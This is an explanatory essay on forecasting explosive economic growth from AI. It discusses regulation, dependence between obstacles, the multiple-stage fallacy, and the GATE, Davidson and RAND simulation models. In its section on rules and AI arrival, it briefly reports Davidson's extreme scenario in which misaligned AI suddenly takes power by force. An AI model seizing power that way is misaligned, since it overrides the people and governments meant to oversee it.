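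Mismeasurement differs from the other obstacles because explosive growth would still happen but would not show up in the statistics. Official GDP estimates have not tended to err in one direction, at least in rich countries. Including free online content would have raised US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Mismeasurement matters a great deal to anyone betting on the published growth rate, but hardly at all to people who want to know how much the world will change.

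The weaker objections fail. Even if research gets harder, the number of AI workers could still grow quickly. Electricity and computers left growth near 2%, but neither made labour something an economy could accumulate. Physical limits would in principle still allow enough computing on Earth for 10¹⁷ simulated workers.

The argument from human preferences deserves more weight than its 1–10% band implies. People still pay to watch human chess players, though computers play better, and Trammell and Korinek suggest customers may also want people to keep working in childcare, the arts, sport and religious services. Erdil and Besiroglu think such work makes up 5–10% of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, which they consider realistic, output could still rise several thousand-fold. With Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, it would rise between 27-fold and 72-fold. This leaves a much smaller margin, though growth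 could still be explosive if the rise happened within about 13 to 16 years.

### Regulation

Governments can slow the economic effects of AI in three main ways, and each changes a different part of a growth forecast.

Regulation such as a licence requirement or a long approval process can delay AI's effect on the economy without necessarily changing what happens afterwards. Its effect on a forecast therefore depends on the forecast's end date. Suppose that advanced AI would otherwise have transformed the economy in the 2040s, and regulation delays this by twenty years. The delay would completely change a forecast of growth in 2045–2049, but it might hardly change the probability of explosive growth by 2100.

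Regulations can reserve tasks for people, for example by requiring a human judge in court. This raises *f*, no matter what AI can do. In the 40-year example, reserving a quarter of all tasks would keep growth below 20% throughout. Many professions already have such rules, which can have this effect without mentioning AI. Liability law can too, if companies are afraid to let AI act alone. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect slow adoption often cite approval and liability as delays that better AI wouldn't remove. Those who expect fast adoption reply that very capable systems could help businesses deal with these delays.

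Governments can also restrict the data and computing power that developers need. Copyright law could keep developers from using much of the text and images they train on. Limits on computing power are fairly easy to enforce at first, because large training runs need big, visible data centres. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that better software steadily weakens a fixed limit. They cite two estimates of efficiency gains in image-recognition software, which imply that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 16 months or every nine months. At those rates, developers could do between 180 and 10,000 times as much with the same computing power after ten years. To keep its original effect, a limit would have to become stricter at the same rate, until it covered computers that anyone could own.

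These methods would also have to work nearly everywhere. Suppose countries with a quarter of world output allow AI to spread freely and grow by 50% a year, while the rest ban it and grow by 3%. World growth is 15% in the first year and passes 30% in the fifth, because the fast-growing countries make up more of the world economy each year. The countries with bans would also see their rivals pulling ahead, economically and militarily.

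This is why Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power. Countries have cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but some that badly wanted them have built them anyway. The controls have still worked better than this suggests, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years. But nine countries adopting AI could be more than enough to speed up growth if they included the largest economies.

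The closest historical precedent in the Epoch review is England's attempt to keep the technology of the industrial revolution to itself. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, workers left anyway, and the government eventually gave up. The example shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from spreading to countries that want it. It is weaker evidence about whether a government could restrict a technology at home, because England was never trying to slow its own factories.

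Governments have often blocked or restricted useful technologies. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, though they still worked. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than fifty years. Most European countries grow no genetically modified crops. In each case, the country had an acceptable alternative, such as coal, slower aircraft or ordinary maize, and gave up only a small part of its income. Banning AI that could multiply output tenfold would mean giving up far more income. But voters would have to believe in that gain before it arrived, and people who expected to lose their jobs would have an immediate reason to oppose the technology. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that there are very few past technologies of this size to learn from.

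Regulation can also matter without any ban. Rinehart (2024) argues in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* that explosive growth assumes frictionless adoption, in which data centres don't wait for permits and businesses change their methods at once. He notes that electricity took about fifty years to replace steam power in the United States. This overstates what the models require, since Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years barely reduce growth in theirs. But permits could still be a serious limit. If permits for data centres and power lines held the growth of computing power to 15% a year, the number of AI workers could grow faster only through better chips and software.

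Events in 2026 give some early evidence on regulation. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement under which the US government would get access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The US government can clearly stop a model at short notice, but this withdrawal lasted 19 days, and blocking explosive growth until 2100 would require restrictions that last for decades.

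Local opposition may last longer. On November 3, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. They complained mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution, so economic gains elsewhere may not change their minds. Builders can still go to other towns or countries, so these votes are more likely to make computing power more expensive than to limit how much of it gets built. They are a reason to place regulation higher in its 10–33% band, particularly for forecasts of US growth over the next twenty years, where even a few years' delay matters.

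## How dependence between the obstacles changes the answer

Erdil and Besiroglu rate five of their nine obstacles "unlikely" to block explosive growth and four "very unlikely". To turn those ratings into a single probability, a forecaster might put 20% on each of the five and 5% on each of the four, which is near the middle of both bands, and multiply. The chance that no obstacle blocks explosive growth would then be

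0.80⁵ × 0.95⁴ = 0.27

Yet Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth "about as likely as not" once AI can do nearly all work, which on their scale means a probability of 33–66%. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

Some of the gap may come from turning words into numbers. The bottom of each band gives 57% and the top gives 9%. Putting 16% instead of 20% on the five stronger obstacles is enough to reach 34%. But the multiplication also assumes that the obstacles are independent, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against exactly that. They use this formula for the chance that at least one obstacle blocks explosive growth, where an obstacle "fails" if it doesn't block it:

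P(at least one blocks) = 1 − P(1st fails) × P(2nd fails | 1st fails) × P(3rd fails | 1st and 2nd fail) × …

If the obstacles are independent, the conditions after the vertical bars make no difference. If the failure of some obstacles makes the others more likely to fail, each later term is larger than it would be under independence. The product is therefore larger, and the chance that something blocks explosive growth is smaller.

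### What the obstacles have in common

Erdil and Besiroglu name two unknowns that could affect many obstacles at once. The one they find more plausible is how much problem-solving power a very large number of AI systems would have, working in parallel for what a person would experience as a long time. If that power is great, AI workers might find substitutes for scarce materials, design cheaper robots and make AI itself more reliable. So learning that one obstacle isn't serious would be evidence that others aren't either.

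If AI workers are less valuable than growth models imply, other obstacles to growth also get worse. Investors have less reason to pay for the next round of automation, so it takes longer. Governments give up less income by restricting AI, so restrictions last longer. Companies also feel less urgency about solving alignment problems.

The other unknown is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If people keep a quarter of all tasks, the 8-fold rise in output at an elasticity of 1/3 becomes a 100-fold rise at 0.7. Over ten years, growth would average 59% a year instead of 23%. The result is the same whether people keep their quarter because AI is unreliable, because the law reserves it for them or because customers prefer them, so a higher elasticity weakens all three obstacles at once.

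Not every obstacle shares these causes. Whether statistical agencies would miss an explosion in growth, for example, has little to do with the elasticity.

### An example with two states of the world

A common factor can change the answer a great deal without changing the probability of any single obstacle. This illustration uses invented numbers and two equally likely states of the world. In the favourable state, AI is good at getting round bottlenecks, so each of the five stronger obstacles has a 5% chance of blocking explosive growth and each of the four weaker ones has a 1% chance. In the unfavourable state, the chances are 35% and 9%. Averaged across the two states, they are still 20% and 5%.

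Within each state the obstacles are independent, so the chance that none blocks is

- favourable state: 0.95⁵ × 0.99⁴ = 0.74
- unfavourable state: 0.65⁵ × 0.91⁴ = 0.08

The average is 41%, compared with 27% if the obstacles were independent. The dependence that causes this increase is fairly weak, with a correlation of 0.14 between any two of the five stronger obstacles.

Applying the union formula one obstacle at a time gives the same answer. The first of the stronger obstacles has a 20% chance of blocking. If it fails to block, the favourable state becomes more probable, and the chance that the next one blocks drops to 17%. As each obstacle fails to block, the chance keeps dropping, to 15%, 12% and 10% for the remaining three. After all five have failed, each of the weaker obstacles has only about a 2% chance of blocking.

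Other patterns of dependence, with the same 20% and 5%, give anything from 0% to 80%:

| How the obstacles are related | Chance that none blocks |
|---|---|
| They overlap as little as possible | 0% |
| Independent | 27% |
| Two states, with chances of 5% and 1% or 35% and 9% | 41% |
| Two states, with chances of 0% and 0% or 40% and 10% | 53% |
| They overlap completely | 80% |

If the obstacles overlap completely, the five stronger ones always block explosive growth together and the weaker ones block it only when the stronger ones do, so they block it in just 20% of cases. If the obstacles overlap as little as possible, each of the five stronger ones blocks explosive growth in a different 20% of cases, so explosive growth never happens.

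The fourth row shows that with these averages and two equally likely states, even odds require the obstacles to almost disappear in the favourable state. Dependence can explain a forecast in the lower part of Erdil and Besiroglu's 33–66% band, but a forecast near the top requires lower probabilities for the obstacles themselves.

The 41% is also an average of two very different numbers, so evidence about the common factor should change a forecast a lot. If one of the stronger obstacles turned out to be harmless, the chance that none of the others blocks would be 51% in the two-state example, compared with 33% under independence. Dependence also makes removing a single obstacle, such as a law, less likely to be enough to speed up growth. The average number of blocking obstacles is 1.2 in both cases, but when at least one blocks, the average is 2.0 in the two-state example and 1.6 under independence.

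### Obstacles that block only in combination

All of these calculations assume that each obstacle either blocks explosive growth by itself or has no effect. But some obstacles could block it only in combination. Suppose the elasticity is 1/3 and full use of AI takes ten years to spread. If customers insist that people do 10% of tasks, output rises 32-fold, or 41% a year. If instead the law reserves a different 15% of tasks for people, output rises 17-fold, or 33% a year. Growth is explosive in both cases. But if both obstacles occur, people keep 25% of tasks and output rises only 8-fold, or 23% a year, which is not explosive.

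If we checked only whether any single obstacle blocks explosive growth, we would count this future as explosive. The probability that no obstacle blocks it alone therefore overestimates the probability of explosive growth, even if every number in the calculation is right. Erdil and Besiroglu say that some objections could matter "especially in conjunction", but they rate each objection separately.

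### Does advanced AI make permissive rules more likely?

Dependence between the obstacles mostly helps the case for explosive growth. Dependence between the arrival of advanced AI and the rules that govern it could help or hurt. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI arrives by some date and a 50% chance that the rules at that date are permissive enough for it to spread. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 15%. In the other rows of this table, which are also invented, the overall chances are still 30% and 50%:

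| Assumption | Permissive rules if advanced AI arrives | Advanced AI with permissive rules | Advanced AI with strict rules | Permissive rules if it doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash | 30% | 9% | 21% | 59% |
| Independence | 50% | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Competition between states | 70% | 21% | 9% | 41% |

The argument for expecting a backlash is that people have little reason to restrict AI until it is very capable. More capable AI could put many people out of work, and its failures would be more alarming. Erdil and Besiroglu think strict regulation is more plausible if large, visible alignment failures frighten people into acting. Governments may also target the strongest models first, as the United States did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

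Competition between states has the opposite effect, because states lose more by falling behind rivals as AI becomes more useful. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, expects human caution to delay the use of AI but thinks competition could limit the delay in strategically important fields. He also expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because these activities face fewer rules and don't deal directly with customers. Rules could therefore be strict in hospitals and courts but permissive in the industries that improve AI.

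Better AI may also be adopted faster for reasons unrelated to politics, such as needing less supervision. *Takeoff speeds report*, the longer text of Davidson's study, describes an extreme version of this, in which regulation prevents AI from having almost any economic effect until misaligned AI suddenly takes power by force. The rules would then stop mattering even though governments had not relaxed them.

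Advanced AI and permissive rules can also go together without a backlash or a race, because strict rules may prevent advanced AI from arriving. Suppose permissive and strict rules are equally likely, and advanced AI has a 42% chance of arriving under permissive rules and an 18% chance under strict ones. The overall chance is still 30%, but 70% of the futures with advanced AI have permissive rules, as in the bottom row. A forecaster who considers only how governments would react to advanced AI misses this, because its arrival is already some evidence that the rules were permissive.

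The sign of the dependence may vary with the forecast date. A backlash can form quickly, as the local votes against data centres in 2026 suggest, while the harm from falling behind other countries builds up over years. That makes the top row more plausible for a forecast of the 2030s and the bottom row for one that runs to 2100. A forecaster who finds the two rows equally likely gets 15%, the same as under independence. So the independent figure can be reasonable even for someone who is sure that the two obstacles are dependent but unsure of the sign.

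### Ways to build dependence into a forecast

Using conditional probabilities, as Davidson's 2021 estimate does, is the most direct way to account for dependence. Fully describing the dependence among nine obstacles, each of which either blocks or doesn't, takes 2⁹ − 1 = 511 probabilities. The union formula needs only nine because it uses the probability that each obstacle blocks given that none of the earlier ones do.

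A forecaster who wants the full description can use fewer numbers by modelling a common factor. Two states and nine obstacles require 19 numbers, one for the probability of the favourable state and two for each obstacle. This method assumes that the obstacles are independent once the state is known, which is wrong if alignment failures lead directly to regulation in both states.

Many inputs to a growth forecast are quantities, such as the elasticity or the cost of an AI worker, and yes-or-no probabilities are awkward for these. Monte Carlo simulations, which run a model many times with randomly drawn inputs, often use rank correlations instead. A rank correlation of 1 means that the highest value of one input comes with the highest value of the other, and so on down the ranking. At −1 the highest value of one comes with the lowest of the other, and at 0 the ranks have no overall tendency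 to move in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* describes a common method, developed by the statisticians Iman and Conover, for producing such a correlation. The program draws values for each input separately, creates correlated scores from the normal curve, and reorders the draws so that their ranks match those of the scores. Only the order of the values changes, so each input keeps the distribution the forecaster chose. Iman and Conover used scores because correlating the ranks directly gave odd patterns, pinched in the middle and fanned out at the ends.

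Copulas offer more control. MathWorks' *Generate Correlated Samples Using Copulas* defines them as functions that describe dependence between variables. For two inputs *X* and *Y*,

P(*X* ≤ *x* and *Y* ≤ *y*) = *C*(P(*X* ≤ *x*), P(*Y* ≤ *y*))

The two probabilities on the right come from the separate distributions, and the copula *C* joins them. Under independence, *C* simply multiplies them.

The choice of copula matters most in the tails. Suppose explosive growth requires two inputs, such as the speed of automation and the elasticity, to both be in the top tenth of their distributions. If the inputs are independent, the chance of this is 1%. With a rank correlation of 0.48 and a copula based on the normal curve, it is about 3.2%. With another copula that has the same rank correlation, but puts both inputs at the same percentile 48% of the time and makes them independent otherwise, it is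 5.3%. Two forecasters could agree on both distributions and the correlation and still give substantially different probabilities of explosive growth.

Vose Software's *Copulas* calls rank correlation "very limited in the patterns it can produce" and recommends copulas as a large improvement, but mainly for fields with plenty of data. There is no data on how regulation, alignment and bottlenecks vary together when advanced AI arrives, because it has not happened before, so a copula for them would be a guess that looks more precise than it is. A named common factor is usually better here because other people can argue about whether it exists.

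### The correlations in Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's model shows what these choices look like in practice. It estimates how long the world will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He calls this interval the takeoff. Progress depends on effective compute, a measure of the largest training run:

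effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

One important input to Davidson's model is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His median is 10³⁶ operations with 2020 software. Another is the gap, which is how many times more effective compute this takes than training AI that can do 20% of the tasks. His best guess is 10,000, but he finds anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. In the model, AI that has automated some tasks speeds up research on software and chips, which leads to more automation.

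Davidson ran 10,000 simulations. For most inputs he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, then drew half the time from the range below the best guess and half the time from the range above it. He also correlated the inputs, and these were the correlations he considered most important:

| Inputs | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of spending in different areas of AI | Strong | If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on chips probably will too |
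| Compute needed for full automation, and size of the gap | Medium | If full automation needs an expensive kind of training, a cheaper kind may be enough for the first 20% |
| Compute needed for full automation, and growth of spending | Medium | If less compute is needed, spending starts from a lower base and can grow faster |

The correlation in the last row is negative because lower requirements go with faster growth. Davidson thinks he set the correlations too high, which makes extreme results too common. But he also keeps every input within its conservative-to-aggressive range, which has the opposite effect. He doesn't say which error is larger.

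A check against what AI could already do adds to the dependence between the compute needed for full automation and the gap. Davidson redraws the inputs, apart from the compute needed for full automation, whenever they imply that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Suppose full automation needed 10³⁰ operations and the gap were a million. AI that could do 20% of tasks would need only 10²⁴ operations, less than the largest training run at the time had used. Low requirements can therefore occur only with small gaps. The check reduces the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000, and it would make the two inputs dependent even if Davidson had drawn them independently.

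In the runs that reach full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's personal interval is wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he allows for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the model leaves out. World output takes a median of 8.4 years to double (about 9% growth a year) five years before full automation, and 2.4 years (33%) two years before it. Davidson warns that these growth rates are too high, because the model assumes that companies use AI as soon as it is ready.

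The most useful result for growth forecasts is that earlier automation comes with a faster takeoff. When Davidson lowers the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, the median date for full automation moves from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortens from 2.9 to 1.7 years. A forecaster who samples the date and the speed independently will produce too few futures in which AI arrives early and growth jumps, or arrives late and growth rises gradually.

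Other results are less reliable because they ignore dependence. If the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a larger gap slows the takeoff but brings full automation earlier, because weaker AI has longer to help with the research. This holds if nothing else changes. But if the takeoff is slow because good training data are scarce, investors might also lose interest, and full automation could come later. Davidson's ranking of the most important inputs has a similar weakness because he varies them one at a time.

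The correlations also cover only the factors in the model. The model leaves out regulation, so a forecaster can't use it to choose between the backlash and competition rows of the earlier table.

### The case against multiplying many steps

Some critics distrust any forecast that multiplies a long list of probabilities. Yudkowsky calls the mistake in such forecasts the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. That put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, but he won the nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky says Silver was probably applying his existing beliefs to the later stages, when he should have asked what he would believe about Trump and voters after watching Trump survive the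 earlier ones.

Yudkowsky also argues that people avoid probabilities close to 100%, even when such values are justified, and overlook other routes to the same outcome. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages "yields systematically low answers", including when those probabilities are meant to be conditional. The post states about 75% confidence that its claims are largely correct.

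Small errors do build up quickly. If a cautious forecaster overstates the chance of each of the nine obstacles by five percentage points, using 25% and 10% instead of 20% and 5%, the chance that none blocks falls from 27% to 16%. Davidson's 2021 estimate may show the same effect, since splitting its second probability in two lowered it from about 75% to 60%.

The reply is that multiplying gives the right answer, however long the chain, if each probability is right given all the earlier steps. A forecaster who refuses to multiply still has to estimate the final probability another way, and a direct guess is harder for others to check. Splitting the question into steps also shows where people disagree, as it did with Davidson and Vollrath.

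Lists of arguments for explosive growth can also bias its estimated probability upward. Erdil and Besiroglu offer three such arguments. A forecaster who gave each a 40% chance of being enough on its own, and treated them as independent, would put the probability of explosive growth at 78%. But all three require AI workers to be cheap and able to do most jobs, so they are likely to fail together, which would make 78% too high. A list of obstacles can also make explosive growth look too probable if the forecaster makes no allowance for obstacles nobody has thought of.

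Estimating the answer both directly and in steps is a partial safeguard, because if the two results disagree, at least one number should be rechecked. The Epoch review can be checked this way. Its introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century, while its discussion gives a 33–66% chance of explosive growth if the automation happens. For both statements to hold, the automation would need a probability of at least 76% if that conditional chance is 66%, and would have to be certain if it is 50%.

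## Simulation models: GATE and RAND

A forecaster who multiplies probabilities has to state how each factor depends on the others. A simulation model's equations can include some of that dependence. If output pays for computing power and computing power raises output, the two rise together in every run without anyone choosing a correlation. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this kind from Epoch AI, which also published the 2023 review. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and "endogenous" means that the model calculates investment instead of taking it as an input.

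### The loop, step by step

In each simulated year, an imaginary planner divides world output, which starts at $110 trillion, between consumption and several kinds of investment. The planner maximizes the average household's well-being over time, counting each year's well-being about 5% less than the previous year's.

Investment buys computing hardware. A dollar initially buys enough hardware to perform 10¹⁸ operations a year, but the price rises steeply if investors buy many chips at once. Under the default settings, the price per chip is 3.75 times normal when the hardware added in a year equals half the existing stock, and ten times normal when it equals the whole stock. About 30% of the stock wears out each year.

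Better software then stretches the hardware. As in Davidson's 2023 model, multiplying computing power by software efficiency gives effective compute. Software efficiency improves like this:

growth of software efficiency = *θS*^(−*φ*)*I*^*λ*

*S* is software efficiency, *I* is research spending, *φ* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra spending helps. The constant *θ* is set so that software initially improves by 70% a year. With *λ* at 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up improvement by only 10%. A similar equation covers hardware design, which initially improves by 27.5% a year. Both rates fall toward zero as software and hardware approach their assumed limits.

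The largest training run determines the share of tasks that AI can do:

share automated = 10% + 90% × (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *C*₁ − log *C*₀)

*C* is the effective compute of that run, adjusted upward because a system can do harder tasks if it works on them for longer. By default, the adjustment is equivalent to about 300 times as much training. *C*₀ is the effective compute at which AI starts to take over new tasks, and *C*₁ is the amount needed for full automation. With the default inputs, *C*₀ is about 10^30.6, and each tenfold increase between *C*₀ and *C*₁ automates another 15% of tasks.

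Output depends on the work that people and AI do together, *T*, and on ordinary machines and buildings, *K*:

output = *A* × *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

The model holds *A*, which stands for all technology outside AI, constant. *T* combines the tasks with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks left to people limit the gains from automating the others. Higher output leaves more to invest, which restarts the loop.

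| Input | Default | Range offered to users |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
| Largest training run at the start | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Part of the distance between those two, in powers of ten, over which AI takes over new tasks | 55% | 40% to 80% |
| Tasks already automated | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| *ρ*, which sets the elasticity between tasks | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
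| Percentage rise in output from 1% more land and other fixed inputs | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |

### Why growth comes so early

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that annual growth in GATE's default run can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it has automated about 50–70%. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3%. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts of an economics podcast say they nearly fell out of their chairs at this figure, and Potlogea and Ho call it "far too aggressive to be plausible".

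One major reason for the early growth is that AI needs little computation to do the easier tasks. In the model, matching one worker takes 10¹⁵ operations a year on the easiest task, a figure based on software that reads printed characters, and 10²⁴ on the hardest, based loosely on the human brain. Once developers had trained a capable enough system, the AI hardware of early 2025 could do the work of about 20 billion people on a task at the 30% mark, but only 10,000 on the hardest.

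AI work on the easier tasks is therefore practically unlimited, so the Epoch review's formula for partial automation applies. With GATE's defaults, and ignoring any new machines and buildings, it becomes

output after / output before = ((1 − *f* before) / (1 − *f* after))^1.65

where *f* is the share of tasks automated. Epoch AI's documentation for the model puts the current trend in training compute at 100,000-fold a decade, or 3.2-fold a year. At that pace AI would take over another 7.6% of tasks each year. A year that began with 30% of tasks automated would bring 21% growth, and one that began with 50% would bring 31%.

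These rough figures are very close to the model's own. Fast growth at a given share of automated tasks therefore follows from the assumption, which nobody has been able to test, that each tenfold increase in computing power automates another 15% of the economy's tasks. It doesn't require extravagant investment.

In the model, AI starts to take over new tasks when the largest training run is about 230 times its early 2025 size. On the current trend, reaching that size would take nearly five years. The planner gets there much sooner because it controls all the world's AI hardware. By the model's estimates, that hardware could do 200 times as much computing in a year as the largest training run had used, so a single run using all of it would almost reach the threshold within a year, even without new chips. In reality, competing companies own the chips and use many of them to serve customers.

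Potlogea and Ho also report that the planner's best plan puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, because full automation would take over much of the work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. They compare this with OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion commitment. They see the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the planner in the default run, unlike any investor, is certain that full automation is possible.

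### Which assumptions the result needs

The same formula shows how much depends on the elasticity and on whether people can change jobs. The table gives growth in a year that begins with 30% of tasks automated, with AI still taking over 7.6% of tasks a year:

| Elasticity between tasks | Displaced workers move at once | Displaced workers never move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 21% | 12% |
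| 0.3 (used by Jones and Tonetti) | 11% | 3% |
| 0.17 (the lowest GATE offers) | 9% | 1.5% |

Potlogea and Ho say that even much tighter bottlenecks typically don't prevent a large acceleration. The middle column is consistent with this, because many displaced workers can make up for a very low elasticity. But if workers don't move and the elasticity is 0.3, growth is close to today's rate.

The compute requirement matters less. If full automation took 10⁴¹ operations, the top of the range, the 21% in the first row would fall to 14%. The acceleration would start much later, though.

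The model has three optional settings meant to make its growth projections less extreme. One stops displaced workers from moving. Another reduces research spending, because AI companies capture only part of the value of their discoveries. The third makes investors unsure how far automation can go. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. This test keeps the default elasticity, so it gives economists who expect strong bottlenecks less reason to change their view than it first appears.

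Potlogea and Ho worry that adding ever more bottlenecks would force the model to give the answer someone wanted. That is a fair concern, but leaving out real obstacles also shapes the answer. They conclude, cautiously, that the probability of growth above 30% by the end of the century is neither below 1% nor above 99%.

### What GATE leaves out

Some omissions make growth look too fast. The model has no robots, and it assumes software alone can replace people in every task. It also leaves out shortages of training data, laws that reserve work for people, and the time businesses take to adopt new methods. The *GATE* paper cites evidence that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond roughly 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Even if software became 10,000 times as efficient, full automation would take a training run of about 10³⁰ actual operations, which is within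 that range.

Other omissions make growth look too slow. AI in the model improves chips and AI software but makes no other discoveries, so the model can't produce the accelerating feedback from ideas that drives Davidson's estimate. Growth tends to level off after full automation instead of continuing to accelerate. Some AI researchers also object that the model doesn't allow for AI systems that rapidly improve their own software without much new hardware.

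In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub recommends the paper for publication but considers the fixed elasticity a significant limitation. AI that handles routine tasks may at first make experienced staff more valuable, but later supervise or replace them. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions might be fragile if the elasticity changed over time or varied a lot across the economy. He also notes that the model adds no new tasks, such as taking part in medical trials of AI-designed drugs. With new tasks for people, the automated share would rise more slowly than the model assumes.

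Golub also wants to see how taxes and subsidies change the results. He questions the assumption that companies do too little AI research, because they don't bear all the risks they create. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours on the paper, is more positive in another review from Epoch AI. He thinks GATE does better than earlier models at showing how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories.

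### The planner's uncertainty and the forecaster's

The option for uncertain investors gives the planner a probability for each of a finite set of automation paths, five by default. The paths are identical at first, but each levels off at a different share of tasks, and one continues to 100%. When AI passes the level at which a path should have stopped, the planner rules that path out and revises the rest:

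new probability of a path = its old probability / total old probability of the paths still possible

Epoch AI's documentation gives an example in which the planner starts with a 50% probability that AI can do at most half of all tasks, 30% that it can do at most 80%, and 20% that it can do everything. Once AI can do more than half, the formula, which is the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives the two remaining paths probabilities of 60% and 40%. The documentation instead gives 55% and 45%, because it splits the rejected 50% equally between them.

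Doubt about how many tasks AI will be able to do reduces investment, because the planner is averse to risk and hardware bought for tasks that AI never masters is largely wasted. In Potlogea and Ho's simulation, the planner faced a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. This doubt and the lower return on research, which had barely mattered alone, together cut first-year AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

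The planner learns with unrealistic suddenness. With those odds, it still sees a 50% chance of failure when AI has automated 29% of tasks, but is certain of success just after 30%. Real investors would learn gradually from delays, failed projects and near misses.

More importantly for a forecaster, these probabilities affect only the planner's choices, and the simulated world always follows the highest path on the list. In the even-odds example, a forecaster who shared the planner's beliefs would give a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks, but the simulation never shows that outcome. Lowering the highest path to 30% wouldn't fix this, because the planner would then know about the limit from the start. The model therefore can't show a world that invests heavily in full automation but fails to reach it.

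The model also treats the elasticity, the price of chips and the equations as known to the planner, though a forecaster should be uncertain about all three. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions, and warns that the program that searches for the best plan can fail for some inputs.

### RAND's two worlds

GATE gives one path for each set of inputs. To get a distribution, a forecaster can use Monte Carlo simulation, as Davidson did in 2023. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, does this with 1,000 runs for an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045, using mostly US data.

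The study compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI only assists people, and its benefits come from making human researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI systems can work alone, do research and create more systems like themselves:

Tool World: output = *K*^0.35 × (*AL*)^0.65

Agent World: output = *K*^0.35 × (*A*(*L* + *ωN*))^0.65

*L* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of AI agents, and *ω* is how many workers each agent replaces. Technology *A* grows through research, unlike in GATE. People and agents are perfect substitutes, so no task needs a human and GATE's bottlenecks don't exist here.

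Sytsma grades the evidence for each input:

| Input | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output saved | 20–30% | Well established |
| Share of output spent on AI hardware | 0.3–10% | Weak |
| Boost that AI tools give a researcher | 10–90% | Weak |
| Work of one agent compared with one worker | 1–10 times | Highly speculative |
| Ideas from one agent compared with one researcher | 1–20 times | Highly speculative |
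| Agents per unit of computing power | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| First year in which agents can replicate | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |
| How strongly cheaper computing multiplies agents | 0.1–1.0 | Pure speculation |
| How AI researchers change the difficulty of finding ideas | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

The draws use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally probable slices and takes one value from each, so even a modest number of runs covers the whole range. Sytsma mentions no correlations, so the inputs appear to be independent. Independence is hard to defend for the two inputs that most affect the results, agents per unit of computing power and spending on AI hardware. If a given amount of hardware could run more agents, it would earn more, and investors would probably buy more of it. Linking the two inputs, for example with a rank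 correlation, would make very fast growth more common.

The study also specifies a distribution for only one of these inputs, the first year of replication, which it treats as uniformly distributed. For agents per unit of computing power, the choice of distribution can change the median by a factor of about 16. A uniform distribution between 0.00001 and 0.01 has a median of 0.005, while a log-uniform distribution over the same range has a median of about 0.0003.

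Growth averages 1.8% a year without AI and 2.0% in Tool World. In Agent World, the mean is 5.8% and the median is 4.6%. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because its agents are inefficient and short of computing power. In some other runs, its lead exceeds ten percentage points a year over the whole twenty years. Agent World starts slowly, so the twenty-year figures understate its later growth. In runs where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, its average lead is more than 25 percentage points by 2045.

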